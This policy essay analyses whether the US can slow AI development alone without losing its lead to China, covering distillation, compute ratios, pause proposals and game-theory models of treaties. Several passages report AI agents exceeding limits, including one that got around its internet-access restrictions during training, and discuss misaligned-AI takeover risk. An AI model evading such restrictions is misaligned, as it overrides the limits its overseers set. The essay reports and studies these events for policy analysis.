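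Suppose a follower's training budget is a sixteenth of the leader's and does not grow. It can match the leader's model once the cost of training it has fallen 16-fold. That would take two and a half years if costs fall 3-fold a year, one year if they fall 16-fold, and about eight months if they fall 60-fold. The measured lag is around half a year, so the old figure of 3 is too low to explain catch-up, unless followers' budgets are much closer to the leader's than people think.

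The gap does not close just because repeating a result becomes cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish an access effect, where more developers can afford a given level of ability, from a performance effect, where the same improvements let every developer get more from its compute. The leader still has the most compute, so it can use a better method to go further while followers use it to reach the leader's level from last year. A leader that stopped advancing would lose the benefit of the performance effect, while the cost of matching it would keep falling.

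Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data, rather than cleverer algorithms, may account for most algorithmic progress. If so, followers can get much of the improvement without discovering anything themselves, by buying the data later or generating similar data from a stronger model.

### How many months drafting is worth

The most explicit attempt to separate drafting from compute comes from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank. ChinaTalk sets out its reasoning in three steps:

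1. The leading US developers have about 16 times as much AI compute as the Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad.
2. Judging by how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, an advantage of that size should produce a lead of about 13 months.
3. Evidence such as DeepSeek's experiments in distilling R1 into smaller models suggests that distillation recovers about 6.5 of those months.

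That leaves a lead of 6.5 months, close to the gap that Epoch AI and others have measured.

The reasoning assumes that each doubling of compute gains roughly the same amount of time. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so 13 months is about three and a quarter months per doubling. Recovering 6.5 months is therefore equivalent to two doublings, which is why 80,000 Hours compares distillation to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

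The estimates match the measured gap closely only if the other channels contribute nothing. If Chinese developers also gain from cheaper data, copied methods and their own inventions, then either distillation is worth less than 6.5 months or compute alone should have given the United States a lead of more than 13. ChinaTalk suspects that total drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months, and thinks the true American lead is about two months longer than the public one because US companies hold models back before release. Together these adjustments would put China more than 15 months behind without drafting, which is longer than IFP's compute estimate allows and longer than ChinaTalk's own summary figure of 13 to 14.

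The starting ratio is also uncertain, because people count different things. The ratio between the computing power each country manufactures is much larger than the ratio between what each can use, since China buys, smuggles and rents foreign chips. Among companies, Epoch AI found that in 2025 Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* works with a national advantage of only five times, and stresses that both countries divide their chips among many companies and non-AI uses. The last column below applies IFP's rate of one doubling every three and a quarter months to each figure.

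| Source | What it compares | US advantage | Lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | The two countries' compute | 5 times | 7.5 months |
| Fist and colleagues | Compute each country can access | 10 times | 11 months |
| IFP, as ChinaTalk reports it | Compute of leading developers, including rented chips | 16 times | 13 months |
| Fist and colleagues | Computing power each country produces | 50 to 100 times | 18 to 22 months |

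How important distillation appears depends largely on the compute ratio assumed. At a ratio of 16, a gap of 6.5 months is left to explain. At 10, the gap is a little over four months, and at 5, compute explains nearly all of the measured lag without distillation. Nobody has a precise count of the chips that Chinese companies rent or smuggle, so both the ratio and the estimated role of distillation are uncertain.

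IFP's later figures do not remove the problem. In August 2026, Fist and colleagues put the US compute advantage at tenfold and its lead at about eight months, and cited an industry estimate that countering distillation could add about seven more. That would be a lead of about 15 months without distillation, longer than the 13 that ChinaTalk reports, even though the compute advantage is smaller. Saif Khan, a co-author, separately told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Some of the same people are behind these estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

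Epoch AI estimated how much compute distillation saves, and found that the saving depends heavily on the test. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the distilled models matched the results of ordinary training with hundreds of times less pretraining compute on a school competition mathematics benchmark, but the saving was only several-fold on graduate-level science questions. Across a broad range of skills, Epoch AI guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap "several times" without closing it. This is compatible with IFP's factor of four, though both estimates rely on the same DeepSeek experiments.

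### The dispute over distillation

The strongest claims that followers depend on distillation come from people who want the US government to act against it. The America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that a lag of a few months, release after release, looks more like a regular cycle of copying than independent invention. Anthropic has written that Chinese developers have come close only through their talent, loopholes in the chip controls and large-scale distillation.

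A steady lag can occur without copying, however. Epoch AI thinks the capability gap has stayed roughly constant because the compute gap has, and two developers growing at the same rate with different budgets would produce the same pattern. We can also infer little about particular companies from the lag. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* (a different newsletter from Interconnects) objects to treating accusations against three companies as a fact about all of China, although Anthropic's September report raised the number of accused companies to five.

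Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, has trained models on synthetic data and thinks outsiders underestimate how difficult distillation is. Adding a stronger model's answers to the training data sometimes makes the student worse, for reasons that researchers have to work out case by case. His larger objection is that the best models now need reinforcement learning at scale. In that stage a model has to learn from its own attempts, not another model's, and generating them takes most of the compute. Lambert accepts that distillation can help a follower catch up quickly in a skill where it is weak, but doubts that it is crucial or that anyone can easily express its effect in months.

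Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra goes further. He thinks copied answers are useful mainly for giving a model enough initial skill for reinforcement learning to start improving it. Developers can get that skill in other ways. DeepSeek's original R1 paper described a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning without starting from any examples of reasoning, although it was less efficient and behaved a little oddly. Western companies pay experts to write out solutions, and Millidge sees no reason why Chinese companies could not hire experts in China. He thinks they copy models because it is much cheaper.

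Millidge shows that Chinese developers could manage without distillation, but the substitutes he proposes require more money, more compute or both. Lambert likewise calls distillation "a shortcut to more compute". Companies that are short of chips would have to do less of something else if they lost this shortcut, and IFP has tried to estimate that loss. The sceptics have good reasons to doubt the estimate, especially its precision, but they have not shown that the loss would be small.

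The size of a follower's model also limits how much it can learn from the leader's. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, R1 scored 80%, while models distilled from it scored 73% with 32 billion parameters and 29% with 1.5 billion. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 400*, describes research on a related "capacity gap". As the teacher model improves, imitating it becomes harder for the student, which eventually stops benefiting from further improvements. If a leader pulled far ahead with much larger models, copying it might therefore become less useful to followers that could not afford models of similar size.

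Some Chinese executives worry about this dependence. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned the company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven cites two press explanations: that he feared White House retaliation, and that he believed copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to overtake. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to originate as well as imitate.

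The dependence could also mislead American policymakers. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman compare this risk to the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when Americans wrongly believed that the Soviet Union had overtaken them in long-range missiles. Chinese models may seem more independent than they are, because their scores partly reflect what their developers learned from American models. Wildeford and Bearman still credit Chinese companies with genuine advances, and concede that how much capability distillation transfers is "unclear and disputed".

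Events in late 2026 have begun to test the competing views. Anthropic and OpenAI tightened their defences, and Anthropic said early evidence showed that distillers were collecting 90% to 99% less data. If IFP is right, the American lead should grow by several months as Chinese developers run short of new data. Ahmed reported in November that DeepSeek was struggling with the new restrictions, and that Moonshot's latest model scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, against 65 for Anthropic's best. But the index had just changed its method, and the US Commerce Department had tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies at about the same time. Zhipu AI reportedly delayed releases because it had lost access to chips. A wider gap could therefore result from either the defences against distillation or the chip rules. Neither situation resembles one in which the leader stops advancing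 while its existing models can still be copied.

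## What happens when only one side slows down

No leading country has stopped developing AI while its rivals carried on, so nobody has measured how the rivals would respond. The second and third premises, that followers would keep going and that unilateral restraint would therefore gain little time or give up the lead, rely on estimates of how fast a follower could move with nobody ahead of it. They also depend on the kind of restraint, since a country that makes its companies test their models more thoroughly would lose much less of its lead than one that makes them stop training.

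### Four kinds of restraint

A full pause stops all improvement of frontier models, including the ones a company keeps for its own use. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written in the week after "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, describes a simple way to enforce one. The government would make each company spend all its compute running existing models for outside customers, leaving none to train new ones. The companies would keep their revenue. Some progress would continue, because they could still generate training data for later use and find cheaper ways to run existing models. AI Futures Project sees a pause as a stopgap until the government has a rule that allows training to resume.

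A cap on research lets development continue with fewer resources. AI Futures Project suggests that companies spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, which would leave 5% for making models more capable. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, because most work mixes the two. The proposed remedy is to make companies publish nearly all the code and results of whatever they count as safety work. A company that used this quota to improve its models would then pay for research that also benefits its competitors. Defining the work to restrict is still an open problem, and in November 2026 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, was asking how to define "capabilities activities" for such a cap.

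Another version would let companies use an AI model to help with AI research only if the model had finished training at least nine months earlier. The rule would be a small burden if AI systems turn out not to speed up research much, so people who doubt recursive self-improvement have less reason to oppose it.

A release delay holds back only finished models, so customers and rivals see new capabilities later while the company's own progress continues.

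The mildest kind of restraint is safety rules that add cost. The American bills debated in 2025 mostly required the largest companies to publish safety policies, protect whistleblowers and test whether their models could help someone cause mass casualties. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that testing would cost perhaps $25 million, about 0.1% of the $25 billion or more needed to train a next-generation model. People at AI companies thought delay and extra staff would bring the total closer to 1% of training costs. If the next round of demands added another 1%, a tenfold American advantage in compute would fall to about 9.8-fold. The Institute for Progress (IFP) assumes that compute doubles every three and a quarter months, which makes that difference worth about three days. Even if the estimate were ten times too low, the loss would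 be less than a month. The third premise is therefore wrong about rules of this sort, and the dispute is about the other three kinds of restraint.

### Spending a lead on safety

A company seven months ahead of its rivals could pause for most of that time, work on making its AI systems safe, and resume before anyone overtook it. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), by Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, builds on this idea. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the plans differ in how much support there is for slowing down to prevent it. Plan A depends on an international agreement. In Plan B, a government backs the leading developers strongly enough to lengthen their lead, possibly by sabotaging rivals. In Plan C, a responsible company is ahead and will spend most of its lead on safety without that kind of help. In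 Plan D, the leading company keeps going and its safety staff do what they can.

Plan C is unilateral restraint by a company. The online summary *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* describes what such a company should do with a lead of one to 12 months. The company would keep going until its models could automate both AI research and safety research, then stop improving their general abilities and put them to work on safety. Each month of a pause would achieve more then than it would earlier, because AI systems would do much of the work. The company would use most of its lead but keep some back, since the systems that eventually take over would also need time to proceed carefully. By waiting, it accepts a greater risk of losing control of its models before the pause.

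This reasoning counts against an early pause. A leader that uses up months of its lead now will not have them when the dangerous systems arrive. The plan makes an exception for a leader with bad security. If China advances mainly by taking American models and methods, it will slow down whenever the United States does, so slowing down early would barely shrink the American lead. American companies could then limit their pace to what China would manage on its own, a policy the plan calls "China match".

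Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, also prefer to wait for a trigger. They would set thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. Once a company crossed a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They want to avoid rules that put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage, and they are unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm.

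Even the people who designed these plans do not expect them to make AI safe. According to *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of Plan C, because a few months is too little time. In an example from AI Futures Project, it takes 18 months at full speed to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work, with a 75% chance of an irreversible takeover. Regulation that kept American companies ahead of China might reduce that chance to around 40%. These numbers are not forecasts, but they show why people who support acting alone may still want a treaty, since the length of a country's lead limits how much it can reduce the risk by itself.

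A company could also stop and let others overtake it, then hand its safety methods to whoever is in front. The roadmap calls this "self immolation" and says chief executives would almost certainly refuse. Even if one agreed, the new leader might not use the methods.

### A worked example

The figures here are illustrative and based on a seven-month lead. A month of progress is what the leader makes in a month at its present speed, so a leader that runs at half speed for a year makes six months of progress.

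If the follower's speed does not depend on the leader, a seven-month lead disappears seven months after the leader stops. If the leader instead works at half speed for a year, it makes six months of progress while the follower makes 12, which leaves a lead of one month.

At the other extreme, the follower depends heavily on drafting. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind without it. If the leader stopped completely, a follower that far back might take up to that long to catch up. The last column of the table uses 13.5 months.

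| What the leader does for a year | Follower unaffected by the leader | Follower that gains nothing more from drafting |
|---|---|---|
| Continues at full speed | 7 months behind | 13.5 months behind |
| Runs at half speed | 1 month behind | 7.5 months behind |
| Stops | 5 months ahead | 1.5 months behind |

The middle column assumes that the follower's steady progress comes entirely from its own chips, staff and ideas, or that it can replace whatever it now copies without slowing down. Chinese developers rely on American outputs, so the column's picture is too pessimistic for the leader.

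The last column assumes that drafting ends on the day the leader slows down, which is too optimistic. The leader's existing models would stay on sale and the methods behind them would keep spreading, so the follower could keep copying until it was nearly level, and only then would it have to make advances on its own. Losing the leader would therefore do more to stop the follower from pulling far ahead than to stop it from catching up. If the leader stopped completely, the gap would probably close in somewhat more than seven months, but well under 13.

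Both columns also assume that the follower wants to continue, and the evidence supports this. Beijing has rejected slowing down. Leicht and Singer think its position may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models, but that has not happened yet. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai also have a commercial reason to continue, because they are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money, according to Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. It is much less certain that followers can keep up the same speed.

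### ChinaTalk's two scenarios

ChinaTalk uses that uncertainty to argue that the United States could slow down alone and stay ahead. It considers limits on inputs separately from release delays and is more confident in its conclusion about the delays.

The first scenario limits what companies can put into research, by restricting compute or the use of AI to automate research. ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Each step up in capability takes several times more compute than the last, so a country that gives up a large share of its compute loses less ground than people expect, especially against a rival that is short of chips.

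At IFP's rate, a company that halves its research compute loses one doubling, or roughly three and a quarter months. Suppose a company now uses half its compute to improve its models. The floors in AI Futures Project's proposal would leave it 5%, and AI Futures Project assumes that published safety research would help capabilities about as much as another 5%. Falling from 50% to an effective 10% is 2.3 doublings, or roughly seven and a half months, which is more than the measured lead.

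The lead would survive a cut that deep only if Chinese developers also slowed down because they had less to copy. IFP's rate comes from comparing developers with different budgets, and nobody knows how well it predicts the effect of a sudden cut. The loss would also build up gradually, as the company fell behind where it would otherwise have been.

In the second scenario, companies keep building but hold new models back for longer. If drafting saves Chinese developers about six months and American companies add six months to their testing, Chinese developers get new models to learn from about six months later, so the balance would hardly change. According to ChinaTalk, the true gap would probably hold and might even widen, because the American companies would still have their unreleased models. A government could combine the two scenarios, using the delay to offset part of the lead lost to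 the input limits.

The argument about delays applies only to drafting that needs a released model. Followers that learn from leaked ideas, hired staff or stolen weights would lose less from a delay. The argument also assumes that Chinese developers can still copy new models once they are released, which the companies' new defences against distillation put in doubt. OpenAI says hired testers who tried to recover its models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54% of the time before its new defences and less than 1% afterwards. If these defences hold, a delay deprives followers of very little, although the lead should also be longer to begin with.

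ChinaTalk is not convinced that measures to stop rivals from training on a model's outputs will hold. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies, and some sell their customers' prompts and the model's answers as training data. Researchers have also trained a model to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary. Other models improved greatly after training on these reconstructions.

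ChinaTalk expects that American developers would lose revenue if they slowed down alone, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese competitors. 80,000 Hours reports that the six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

Delaying releases also does little about the dangers that led people to call for pacing. One of the models that escaped during OpenAI's test in July was kept for internal research, so a rule about releases would not have covered it. A government that relied on delays would protect its lead and give the public time to prepare, but recursive self-improvement could continue inside the companies.

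### The argument from compute

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Avi Parrack (2026) of the research organisation Forethought assumes that pacing AI would be good for safety and asks whether it would harm American national security. By pacing, he means limiting research, for example by capping its compute, while companies continue to deploy AI. He concludes that such limits seem unlikely to do serious harm to US security, because America's real advantage over China is a lead of several years in compute, which slowing research would not use up.

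Parrack puts that advantage at about nine to one. A single leading American company has roughly 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, which he thinks might make its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally capable models. The speedup is less than 3.5 times because some of the work cannot be done in parallel. These two figures imply that research speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, so an American company that limited itself to twice its Chinese rival's research compute would still work about 1.4 times as fast, and would free about two-fifths of its compute for safety and security.

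The United States could also run far more copies of its models. If China used half its compute for research and the United States as a whole matched that amount, the United States would have about 17 times as much compute left as China for everything else, including AI workers in the economy and the armed forces. If three American companies each matched China's research compute, the ratio would be 15, which hardly affects the argument.

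The argument is weakest in its claim about research speed. American companies have had far more compute for years, but their lead has averaged seven months since 2023 and has not grown steadily. One explanation is that followers copy enough to make up for having less compute. Parrack accepts that the lead is worth little if China can close it by distilling models, stealing weights or copying secrets, and says that American companies are not on track to secure themselves against a state. He counts this in favour of pacing, because a slower pace would give them time to improve their security. Until they do, having more compute does not guarantee that a leader would make up the time it lost by slowing down.

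Parrack also suggests that a company might lose no time by slowing down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months in 2026, and a steadier pace might have avoided them. This is plausible, but it relies on one company's experience, and the same setbacks might have happened at a slower pace.

### Objections to slowing down alone

Parrack considers the possibility that China can pool its compute and the United States cannot. The nine-to-one ratio compares whole countries, but a single developer trains each model. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one developer to match American capabilities. When the largest American training runs used about 100,000 chips, CSIS judged that China had enough chips to match them and might keep pace as clusters grew to 300,000 or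 500,000.

If the American leader has 3.5 times the compute of each Chinese developer, three Chinese developers that pooled all their compute would have almost as much. They could have more if the leader were also holding back. American companies would find it harder to pool their compute in response, because the president may be able to use antitrust law to stop them from coordinating, as Leicht and Singer note.

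Pooling its developers' compute would help China less as models grow. CSIS expects a single frontier training run to need millions of chips by 2030, and RAND thinks export controls may start to constrain China more as clusters get bigger. China would also have to choose between putting the pooled compute into one project and splitting it among several. No source shows that China has begun pooling, but a visible American slowdown might give it a reason to try.

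The argument also fails if export controls fail. According to IFP figures reported in Hindustan Times, China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute by renting it remotely and another fifth from smuggled chips. The United States could also relax the controls. Astral Codex Ten cites an IFP calculation that selling advanced chips directly to China would shrink the American compute advantage from between 10 and 30 times to about two times. At IFP's rate, a twofold advantage gives a lead of just over three months. Pausing for a year would be much riskier with so small an advantage.

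Washington moved in the opposite direction with a Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers certain foreign data centres that rent large amounts of advanced compute to Chinese companies, and some operators must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that losing all access to foreign compute might lengthen the gap between its major releases from about six months to more than a year. Kyle Chan told VOA that defences against distillation would affect updates to existing models sooner, while limits on renting chips would hurt the large pretraining runs behind new flagships.

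If both kinds of pressure last, Chinese developers will find it harder to exploit an American slowdown. But they have ways around the rule. Middlemen might lease compute in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan, and China could let in a large number of Nvidia chips reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group called 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese chips can sustain long training runs.

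The United States could also lose its lead by accident if it paused for too long because it overestimated that lead. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind the leading American models, but on the tests DeepSeek chose, it was only two months behind. After a six-month pause, the United States would still be two months ahead if the higher figure was right, but four months behind if the lower one was. Either side might also be hiding better models.

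AI Futures Project would let the American government relax its limits if China sped up, and tighten them if China adopted similar rules. These adjustments would correct errors only if the government noticed China's changes in time to act. A company that had let its preparations lapse would still need months to train its next model.

Recursive self-improvement creates a further problem, because existing models may already be good enough to speed up research, and a pause on developing new models would not remove them. By May 2026, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's new code. If Chinese developers are seven months behind, they would have models of about that standard by the end of 2026, whatever the leaders did. They could also use American models for research, through the resellers if necessary. A pause would increase the supply of those models if it made American companies spend all their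 compute on customers.

In that case the follower's progress would speed up, and the table above would understate the danger to a leader that stopped. A follower with a ninth or a sixteenth of the compute would still run fewer AI researchers and experiments, so the leader could gain more from automation once it resumed. The order in which the two sides reach this stage therefore matters, and a leader that stops just before reaching it takes the greatest risk.

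AI Futures Project calculates that always capping research at the same percentage of compute would add most of the extra time while models were still fairly weak. Time would be worth more later, when models are more dangerous and also more helpful for safety research. The nine-month rule on automated research would do better because it would slow progress more at higher levels of capability.

### What happened when developers held back

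Developers have held back alone several times, but only briefly. Chinese companies did so first, in 2023, when they delayed releasing models for three to six months after the launch of ChatGPT while regulators wrote rules for generative AI and worked through the first approvals, as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment explained in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. China's lag on Epoch AI's index peaked at 14 months in May 2024. The delays may have contributed, but the United States also sharply restricted chip exports in 2023. Chinese developers later recovered much of the ground, which was easier for them than it would be for a leader because they could follow American companies that had kept going.

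Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which safeguards the company needs as its models become more capable. Earlier versions included a pledge to pause development if the safeguards were inadequate, but Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

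The change makes the third premise company policy. It allows a company to slow down when it is actually ahead, and the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November fits that description. A few days earlier, Ahmed had listed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 as the highest-scoring public model on the Artificial Analysis index.

OpenAI held back because its agents had repeatedly got out of control. In August, after the Hugging Face break-in, it paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, Axios reported. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI said that on 20 September an agent in another training run got around limits on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. The company stopped the run and said it would also pause other training and testing in which its most capable models used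 tools. It then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

OpenAI's American rivals kept launching models. By mid-November, Google had released two Gemini 4 models, Argon and Carbon, with safety reports that Redwood Research found unconvincing. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and later Fable 5.2. On 7 September, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra joint first with an Anthropic model, but by late November OpenAI had fallen behind Anthropic.

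OpenAI was still ahead of every Chinese developer, as were Google and Meta, so it lost ground to a domestic competitor first, as one would expect when a single company slows down. OpenAI's pauses are poor evidence of how Chinese developers would respond to a national slowdown, because the pauses lasted only weeks, other American companies kept advancing, and new US chip rules and the defences against distillation came in the same autumn.

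## Why the failure of one-sided restraint might call for an agreement

Even if a country that holds back alone loses its lead, both governments would want a treaty only if each preferred holding back together to racing, and they would keep it only if neither gained much by breaking it. Game theorists study such choices with payoff tables, and two of their standard games lead to different advice about AI.

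### Two games

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) gives an example in which two countries each choose whether to pause AI development or race. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4. They split the control equally if they make the same choice, but a country that races alone takes all of it. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. A catastrophe would destroy everything of value to both, and its probability is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race.

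The two countries in this example are the United States and China. The first number in each cell is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. If the United States races alone, it has an 80% chance of keeping a total value of 5, for an expected value of 4. Subtracting the cost of 0.8 leaves a payoff of 3.2.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.6, 3.2 |
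| US races | 3.2, 0.6 | 1.0, 1.0 |

The United States and China are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and receive a payoff of 1.0, although each would receive 2.5 if both paused. A promise to pause is not enough, because each side gains by breaking it, so an agreement has to change the payoffs by detecting and penalizing violations.

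Suppose instead that a single uncontrolled AI system anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe, so that one country racing creates the same 40% risk as two.

| | China pauses | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US pauses | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.4, 2.2 |
| US races | 2.2, 0.4 | 1.0, 1.0 |

A country now does best by pausing if its rival pauses, but it still prefers to race if it expects its rival to race. This situation is called a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all help, and who may each settle for a hare if they doubt the others. On these numbers, a government should pause if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause. An agreement mainly has to supply that confidence, since neither side wants to cheat if it expects the other to pause.

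With Gan's other numbers unchanged, the game switches when the risk from one country racing alone passes 34%. The exact figure means little, because Gan chose the stakes for illustration and says no evidence guides them. But the switch shows how much depends on how likely each government thinks it is that control of AI will be lost. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was lagging behind a rival. An official who put the risk from racing alone at 20% would face the game in the first table. The two governments may also disagree about the risk. If Washington feared the technology more than Beijing did, Washington might keep a pause willingly while Beijing was tempted to break it.

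A government might prefer a race to a joint pause because it thinks the danger is small and the economic gains are large. Game theorists call this deadlock, and no treaty can help because there is nothing to agree on. Both governments' public positions in late 2026 are consistent with deadlock, though governments also have reasons to hide what they would concede before negotiations.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, argue that governments should see the race to AGI less as a prisoner's dilemma than they do now. They start with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. They then lower mutual racing to 1, because a race increases several dangers, including nuclear instability, and leaves less time for safety research. They also lower racing alone to 3, because the winner may not gain lasting control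 over its rivals. With these payoffs, a country gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, and any further doubt about the value of winning makes the game a stag hunt.

They also think that racing makes a rival more likely to race, which a single payoff table cannot capture. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that is certain to race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic. Someone who thinks the dangers are smaller, or the prize larger, can accept their reasoning and still conclude that the situation is a prisoner's dilemma.

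In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), whether firms race or hold back also depends on the level of danger. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed rate, and both risk disaster whenever the leading firm's capability exceeds what is safe. Lasting restraint is impossible if the risk is below (1 − g)(α − β), and perpetual racing is impossible if it is above (1 − g)α. In between, either can happen, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of the maximum speed of development, α is how quickly a firm's profit grows with its own capability, and β is how quickly that profit shrinks with its rival's capability. Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs, which favours restraint. Fudenberg and Koh wrote about companies, but think the results might apply to the United States and China.

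### "Racing to the Precipice"

An earlier model, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), shows why competitors might neglect safety. In the model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

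A team that wins successfully gets 1, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The higher μ is, the more skill matters compared with taking risks.

In the simplest case, nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety, s, by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to the team. But the team would already win one time in n, where n is the number of teams, and lowering its safety makes those wins more likely to end in disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en), so more teams or more enmity make everyone less careful.

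Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with e = 1 and μ = 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, 2 teams | Chance of disaster, 5 teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Information about capabilities is dangerous because a team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble on safety, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. Extra teams can reduce the risk, though, when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, because the winner is then more likely to be a strong team that had no need to gamble. Lower enmity between teams always helps. With five teams and no information, halving it cuts the risk from 60% to 20%.

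The result about information may not count against a treaty, even though inspectors would tell each side something about the other's progress. The teams in this model choose their safety level once and cannot react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can react, and hidden progress makes restraint harder because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds. Inspectors could also check whether a country was staying below a limit without revealing how good its models were.

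The model leaves out time and copying, so no team can slow down, catch up or recover from second place. Armstrong and colleagues mention agreements only briefly, as a way for teams to escape the race to the bottom, and do not ask whether the teams would keep them. They also assume that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, though they acknowledge that a fuller model could vary it.

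### Gap size and willingness to sign

When every team knows the others' capabilities in that model, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e. A team with a large enough lead can be completely safe and still win, but a leader with close rivals cannot. When the teams are nearly even, both sides can therefore gain from a limit that binds them equally. A leader far ahead needs a treaty less, which is part of the appeal of the wide-lead strategy.

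The trailing side may think a freeze would keep it permanently in second place. In Fudenberg and Koh's restrained outcome, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. The leader may wait for it, and the two hold back together only once they are level. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) gives weak support for the same worry. It found that a player's position in the race affected how safely the player behaved, but this finding came from exploratory analysis of a short, stylised race in which the risks fell on the individual player.

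Gan's formula shows when a trailing country might refuse a freeze. Suppose it expects 60% of the control if the race continues but would have only 40% under a freeze. With Gan's original risks, it would still be better off signing (2.14 against 1.24). If it thought racing added nothing to the 10% risk of catastrophe, it would be better off refusing (2.14 against 2.26). Where the follower expects the race to lead therefore matters as well as the present gap. Chinese leaders might welcome a freeze if they thought chip controls would put them further behind every year, but would reject it if they were confident of overtaking.

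An agreement is easier to sign but harder to keep when the two sides are nearly equal. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind takes 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped, because the follower makes much of its progress by copying and has less to copy as it gets closer. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and relies on its own research takes only 4.4 months. Deterring this second follower from cheating takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring, because the leader has less time to respond.

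### What a cheat would gain

The payoff of 3.2 for racing alone is based on the assumption that getting ahead brings control of everything. If leads disappear within months, a cheater may gain much less. Gan simulates a follower that breaks a 36-month pause on the first day while the leader waits the full time. The follower overtakes the paused leader after 12 months. But it then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at about 13% of the pace the leader would have at the same capability. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, in month 39.6. In that case, cheating benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead before then, for example to gain a military advantage.

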